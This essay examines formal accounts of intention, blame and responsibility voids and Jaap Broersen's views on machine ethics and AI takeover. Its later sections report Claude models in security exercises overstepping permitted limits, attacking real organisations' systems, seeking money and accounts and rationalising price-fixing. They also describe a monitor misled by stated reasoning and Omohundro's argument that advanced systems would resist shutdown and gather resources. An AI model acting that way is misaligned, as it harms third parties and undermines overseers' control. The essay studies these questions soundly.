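Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action not affected that outcome. In the trolley problem, a man pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one. He would have pulled the lever even if doing so had killed no one, so by this definition he does not intend the death. In Ramírez Abarca's logic he does intend it, provided he intends to save the five and knows that doing so will kill the one.

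The counterfactual definition has its own weakness, since its results depend on how one describes the case. Suppose the side track loops back, so that only the collision with the one person stops the trolley from reaching the five. The man intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, but he intends the death if one variable covers both. Sander Beckers, who worked on causation in the REINS team, suggested another awkward case, in which a student studies to get good grades and, through them, a job, and either would be reason enough to study. In the obvious model, she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

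They also object to stit logic itself, which they say "lacks counterfactuals" and will therefore have difficulty with standard examples of causation. They were criticizing a 2014 paper by Lorini, Longin and Mayor, but the objection also applies to Ramírez Abarca, whose definitions are built the same way. In one standard example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy is standing by with his own rock and would have thrown it if she had not. Suzy had no option that guaranteed the bottle's survival, so ◇[α]¬φ is false, and by the formulas in the table she is not even causally responsible.

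Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on the others. Here Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. To test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, one sets her throw to "no" and keeps Billy's at its actual value, "no". The bottle then stays whole, so her throw was a cause. An investigator needs a test like this to find out which of two systems caused an accident when the other was a backup. Stit logic lacks such a test but could gain one. The Amsterdam thesis *Where responsibility takes you* (2020) combines logics of agency with counterfactuals to analyse causal responsibility.

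Causal models also allow a finer measure of blame. Let δ be the amount by which an action made the outcome more likely than some alternative would have done. The degree of blame relative to that alternative is

δ · (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N,

where N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the extra cost is zero if the alternative was no costlier. The agent's overall degree of blame is the highest that any alternative yields. For the driver under threat, suppose that driving on makes the officer's death certain and stopping would have prevented it, so δ is 1. If losing her family would cost her three quarters of N, her degree of blame is ¼. She gets a discount because stopping would have cost her so much, and nobody has to decide what she intended. The discount does depend on N, though, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that its size is somewhat subjective.

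They can also choose which probabilities to use. If a doctor has not read the warnings that came with a drug, they judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. The same method would assign blame to an anaesthetist who never looked at the patient's chart, whom the doxastic ought excuses. The time the calculation takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions and of situations the agent considers possible. Ramírez Abarca, by contrast, left open whether his full logic of responsibility is decidable.

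### Responsibility voids

Suppose three directors vote on whether to release braking software with a dangerous fault, and the majority decides. All three vote yes. None of them could have guaranteed a rejection, because the other two might have outvoted her, so none is even causally responsible for the release. But if we treat the three as a single agent G, then [G]φ ∧ ◇[G]¬φ is true, meaning that together they released the software and could have rejected it. A case like this, in which a group is responsible but none of its members is, is called a responsibility void.

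Under the same formulas, even a two-to-one vote leaves a void, although either director who voted yes could have stopped the release by voting no. Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure avoids this result by giving a voter on the winning side a degree of responsibility of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before hers became decisive. Each director who voted yes has degree 1 if the vote is two to one and degree ½ if it is unanimous. How often voids occur therefore depends partly on how one defines individual responsibility.

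Group duties raise a similar difficulty. If no traffic law specifies a side, the two cyclists riding towards each other ought together to avoid a collision, but neither has an individual obligation to keep left or to keep right. This is because keeping left is better for each only if the other also keeps left, and the same holds for keeping right. Both can therefore fulfil all their individual obligations and still collide. A shared plan, such as the British rule to keep left, gives each of them a definite duty, and anyone who breaks it is responsible at least for the breach. REINS's *Publications Hein Duijf* lists a 2016 article by Tamminga and Duijf on collective obligations, group plans and individual actions, and a 2018 article by Duijf on responsibility voids and cooperation.

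A group can prevent voids by making one person dictator, since someone who decides alone is responsible for everything. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) review earlier work on alternatives. They call voids "gaps" and treat the two words as equivalent. Naumov and Tao studied procedures with several steps in which everyone can see what has happened so far. Such a procedure is free of voids if and only if, however it unfolds, at some step one participant can guarantee either result. They call this an elected dictatorship. Duijf and Van De Putte worked out which procedures are free of voids when all participants judge the options at the same time by fixed criteria.

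Jiang and Naumov look at procedures in which participants act in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did. This sometimes prevents cases where nobody is responsible. In one of their examples, a dance team of one woman and two men will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If they choose their costumes independently, none of them can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

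Having the three directors vote in turn would not solve the problem. If the first two vote yes, neither of them could have guaranteed a rejection, and the third can no longer change the result. If the first votes no and the other two vote yes, those two are both responsible, because each could have secured a rejection. Jiang and Naumov call the second case diffusion of responsibility and consider it harmful because people who share responsibility tend to blame each other or wait for somebody else to act.

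Their most troubling case is clemency for a prisoner on death row, which in many American states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If both refuse, each has made the execution certain, but neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live, so nobody is responsible, whichever decides first. This void comes from the same demanding condition that makes Ramírez Abarca's formulas lenient. If the condition required only that the execution was avoidable, at least the party that refused first would be responsible.

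Jiang and Naumov then ask how hard it is to check a given procedure for these defects. They describe procedures by logical formulas, because a table of all combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of participants. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". Checking for voids is Π₃-complete, which adds another "for every" to that form. Neither problem is likely to have an efficient general algorithm. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither defect is only Π₂-complete, so in the worst case it is easier to verify that every bad outcome has exactly one responsible participant than to verify that it has at least one.

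## Broersen's views on moral machines and the dangers of AI

Besides asking who is answerable for what machines do, the REINS team worked on machine ethics, the study of how machines could take moral and legal rules into account in their decisions. Broersen wanted engineers to write moral rules down rather than have machines learn morality from data. He also thought that warnings of an AI takeover were unfounded and that people's real mistake was to overestimate AI. In 2025, however, he welcomed the trust that people were beginning to place in chatbots.

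### Moral rules instead of moral examples

In October 2018 Broersen came across an article suggesting that people could train an AI to identify good and evil and then learn morality from it, on the grounds that people are biased and a well-trained machine would not be. He gave three objections in REINS's *Can we build artificial moral agents using machine learning?* First, learning systems copy the biases of whoever supplies their examples, and probably magnify them. Second, they are good at finding correlations but bad at finding causes, and confusing the two is a major source of bias. Third, he thought the article's biggest mistake was probably to treat morality as whatever a huge set of moral examples has in common. Examples from a society that kept slaves, for instance, might well have approval of slavery in common.

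A year earlier he had made a related complaint about AlphaGo, the program that taught itself to play Go better than any human. In REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), he pointed out that its knowledge is entirely implicit, so people can access it only by playing against the program. That matters more in ethics than in Go, because people usually want reasons for a moral decision.

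The team's final report, published on CORDIS, instead proposes giving the machine defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to stronger rules or exceptions. Each rule has a weight, which changes with "moral feedback" from the people around the machine. The machine can also learn new rules through inductive logic programming, a technique from the 1990s that generalises or specialises existing rules to fit positive and negative examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) supports this combination on the grounds that ethical rules tolerate exceptions and that inductive logic programming does not need huge amounts of training data.

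A hypothetical care robot has two rules. It keeps quiet about anything a patient tells it in confidence (weight 3), and it tells a nurse if a patient is in danger (weight 2). A patient confides that she has stopped taking her heart pills. Both rules apply, and the robot keeps quiet because confidentiality weighs more. The nurses object, so the robot moves one point from confidentiality to danger, which makes the weights 2 and 3. The next day the patient admits to smoking a cigarette on the balcony. That is slightly dangerous too, so the robot tells a nurse. Now the patient objects, and the weights go back to 3 and 2. No pair of weights gives the right answer in both cases, so the adjustments could go on forever.

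The robot needs a narrower rule about danger. Suppose it has collected four verdicts:

| What the patient confides | What people want the robot to do | Is medication involved? | Is her life at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has stopped taking her heart pills | Tell a nurse | Yes | Yes |
| She took far too many sleeping pills | Tell a nurse | Yes | Yes |
| She smoked a cigarette | Keep quiet | No | No |
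| She skipped lunch | Keep quiet | No | No |

Inductive logic programming can now specialise the rule by adding a condition that fits the first two cases and excludes the others. Both "her life is at risk" and "medication is involved" do this. A robot that learned the medication condition would tell no one if a patient confided that she had chest pains.

The proposal's main advantage is that a nurse who read that rule could see the mistake and correct it, which she could not do with the numbers inside a neural network. But Broersen's 2018 objections also apply to the proposal. The robot still learns from examples, and these four examples do not settle when it is right to break a confidence. It can also absorb bias from the feedback, for instance if the staff object less often when it ignores the complaints of confused patients. And before it can apply either rule, it has to recognise a confidence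 or a danger, and engineers would probably use a neural network trained on data for that.

Broersen did not always favor rules. In an early post on the REINS blog, he suspected that self-driving cars would do better with a consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes.

### Conflicts between rules

Broersen had already studied conflicts between a machine's rules. In default logic, a rule has the form "if *a* holds, and nothing rules out *b*, conclude *b*". Conflicting rules can produce rival sets of conclusions. In *Arguments, responsibilities and moral dilemmas in abductive default logic* (2016), Broersen, Sjur Dyrkolbotn and Truls Pedersen assume that an agent is not responsible for conclusions it must draw from its rules, because responsibility requires a choice. A rule-based agent can therefore be responsible only if it faces a dilemma about how to apply its rules. They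 argue that existing definitions of a dilemma are too broad, because they include moral conflicts that leave the agent no choice.

The care robot seems to be in that position. Its two rules conflict, but the weights determine which one it follows, so on this view the robot is not responsible for keeping quiet. An investigator would have to look at whoever set the weights or gave the feedback. If the weights were equal, the robot would face a real dilemma and might itself be responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the project's premise that only human operators and designers can be responsible.

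In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) examine where such rankings come from. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, the four kinds of rule in an agent architecture that Broersen and others introduced in 2001. In one example, adapted from Horty, an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and comes across a drowning child on the way. The original architecture would have two rules, "if you promised, meet your friend" and "if a child is drowning, help". The designer gives the second rule higher priority but leaves the reason implicit.

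In the revised architecture, the agent also reasons backwards from its purposes, which Pandžić and colleagues call abduction. It ought to help the child in order to save a life, and it ought to meet its friend in order to keep a promise. Because the designer ranks saving lives above keeping promises, the agent forms the intention to help, and its earlier intention to go to lunch drops to priority 0.

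This lets the agent explain its actions better, since it can cite the value of a life and not just a number attached to a rule. But the designer still has to supply the ranking of values, and the architecture cannot learn it from other people's reactions. Pandžić and colleagues planned to replace the priorities with rules about what matters more in a given situation, and suggested combining their algorithms with statistical learning.

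Their work belonged to a project on weakness of will that Broersen led from 2021 to 2024. Utrecht University describes its aim as using AI to learn people's habits and tell them when those habits stood in the way of their goals. Broersen has worked with logic throughout. According to the programme for Studium Generale Maastricht University's public lecture *Responsible Machines?* (2022), he would argue that logic is indispensable for programming machines responsibly.

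### How developers train the conduct of language models

Developers of language models have mostly taken the opposite approach. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, they give it tasks and reinforce the behaviour they want. They then put it in invented situations and count how often it misbehaves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such test in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It was a security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real situations.

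Anthropic also measured "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. This has generally become rarer since the Claude 4 models of 2025. Adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced it further on a test that Anthropic kept out of training. These results count against Broersen's view that using machine learning for this purpose is a mistake, because the models' conduct improved without anyone writing defeasible rules.

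The remaining failures differ somewhat from the ones he predicted. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but in a simulated business it found justifications for taking part. It had learned the right moral judgement but did not act on it. A rule with enough weight might have prevented this, provided the system recognised that it was price-fixing. Rules would also have made it easier to find out what went wrong. Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

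### Overestimation and the search space

In the final report, the team dismissed the fear that AI will take over, writing that such warnings "vastly overestimate what AI is and will be capable of". They saw the overestimation as the danger, because it leads people to delegate responsibilities to machines that cannot handle them. Broersen had criticised examples of such overestimation on the blog. When news reports credited three small Nao robots with a degree of self-consciousness, he called it a gross exaggeration, since the robots had needed only simple logic to solve a familiar puzzle.

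His earlier posts claimed less about the takeover itself. He complained that nobody had explained to him why there would be an "intelligence explosion", and added that people's tendency to outsource responsibilities was worrying enough without one. (He did not object to all outsourcing. The 2022 paper suggests that AI could help people "outsource the will" when their habits get in the way.) Worrying about outsourcing does not rule out a takeover, so the claim that the warnings have no ground at all needs a further argument. Broersen offered one in December 2018 in REINS's *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*.

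He was replying to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, is a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses the actions that best serve its goal and can foresee being switched off, it will try to prevent this, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to acquire energy, matter and computing power, since these help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

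Broersen first objects that chess programs do not have goals, although their designers do, but he is willing to speak of a program's goals because it is useful. His main argument concerns the search space, the set of possibilities that an algorithm looks through. For a chess program, these are chess positions and moves. Stopping someone from pulling the plug is not a move in chess, so the program cannot choose it, however much computing power it has. Broersen concludes that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space in which its designers defined them, whether the program uses hand-written rules, neural networks or some other technique.

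Broersen anticipated the reply that one could imagine a chess program whose search space extends beyond the game. He wrote that this reply begs the question. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This is a large concession, because Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", so his chess robot already has more in common with the drone than with an ordinary chess program. Broersen gives a good reason not to fear chess software, but he does not show that a system able to act in the world would be safe. His argument is therefore less reassuring the more such systems people build.

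Developers have since built many agents based on language models. Such an agent receives a task in words and a computer to carry it out on, and it can try any command the computer will accept. Broersen doubted that a completely general search space would be manageable, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. Developers have not had to define such a space, because they gave the agents general tools instead.

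Anthropic's assessment describes four incidents in which such agents went further than anyone intended. Claude models were taking part in security exercises with fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access. The testers thought they had confined the models to a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. This challenges Broersen's premise that designers define the search space. In chess they do so through the rules of the game, but the search space of an agent on a computer is whatever the computer allows, and the designers may be wrong about what that is.

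Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, so configuration errors do not fully explain the behaviour.

Broersen could answer that these models resemble his drone, because their testers had asked them to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. That is a fair description, and his concession already allows for such cases. But his argument then exempts only systems confined to a narrow space from the warnings, so it no longer supports the claim that the warnings are groundless.

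The incidents do not fully match Omohundro's predictions either. One model looked for money and accounts it needed for its task, which resembles the pursuit of resources he described. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop the exercise. One model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

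Broersen's warning about overestimation holds up better. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can put its reasoning into words, but those words may not reliably explain why it acts. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the most serious incident because it judged from the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anyone who relied on that monitor would have delegated a responsibility to a machine that could not handle it, and the mistake would have been serious because the monitored model could do real damage.

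### Chatbots, bias and the climate

On 9 October 2025 Broersen gave a talk on AI as an ally of the climate at a festival in Utrecht's university library (Utrecht University, *One Book One Campus*, 2025). He discussed it a few days later with the university paper DUB. In *I never thought I’d ever portray AI as a climate ally*, he argues that language models have read so much more than any person that their "biases are somehow outpaced", and that extreme opinions and conspiracy theories tend to even out statistically. In his view, a company that tries to give its model a political leaning has to work against everything the model has already learned. Broersen therefore hopes that voters and politicians who use chatbots will move closer to the scientific consensus on climate change.

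Broersen argued in REINS's *Wat are the origins of bias in AI systems?* (2018) that machines can be biased even if their data are not. He was replying to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had said that machines are not racist or sexist but people are. For example, a system that learns from data about academics may conclude that women are not good logicians. The data correctly show that there are few female logicians, but the system overlooks whatever common cause explains this. Broersen thought that such systems would need explicit symbolic knowledge to reason better, though he did not know how to make that work.

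Reading more text may not fix this. A system that mistakes a correlation for a cause may only become more confident as it sees more data. The two views are compatible if the later one covers only questions, such as those about climate change, that experts have already answered in writing often enough to outweigh the errors. Averaging will not help where most of what people write is wrong, and Broersen himself had denied in 2018 that a machine could find morality in what a huge number of examples have in common.

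His attitude to trust is harder to reconcile with the final report, where he warned that people overestimate AI and rely on it too readily. In the interview he calls it "a positive development" that people are starting to trust something with so much knowledge, although he adds that they cannot trust it on everything. He had also been less hopeful about AI and misinformation before. According to an earlier post on the REINS blog, fighting fake news with AI is much harder than many people think.

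In a Dutch comment below the interview, a reader objected that Broersen never explains how the biases are outpaced. The reader wrote that anyone can get a chatbot to confirm that the earth is flat with the right prompt, and that laypeople, who cannot tell good answers from bad ones, will get lost in contradictory results and conclude that climate change is probably not so serious. The reader gives no evidence for this, but the point about prompts identifies a gap. Broersen considers what a company might do to bias a model and says nothing about users who steer it towards what they already believe.

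The reader also thinks that the owners of these companies can make their models promote climate denial. Changing a model's leaning may be difficult, as Broersen says, but his own example suggests that it is possible. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, at first followed the scientific consensus and even named Musk as the biggest spreader of climate misinformation. DUB adds that Grok has reportedly since become more likely than its competitors to deny climate change.

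An opinion piece in the same paper, DUB's *AI as a climate ally?*, questions whether better information would change many minds. It argues that people deny climate change because accepting it would conflict with their identity, interests or worldview, and that a chatbot does not change that. Any effect also depends on who asks. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who have used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and considers it plausible that people concerned about the climate will increasingly ask chatbots which actions help most. Those people already accept the consensus that Broersen hopes chatbots will spread.

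Broersen admits he does not know whether AI's benefits would make up for the energy it consumes. He expects the investment boom to collapse for lack of new training data, and hopes the fewer companies left will use less energy. The reader expects the survivors to be a few American companies with an even stronger hold on what people believe.
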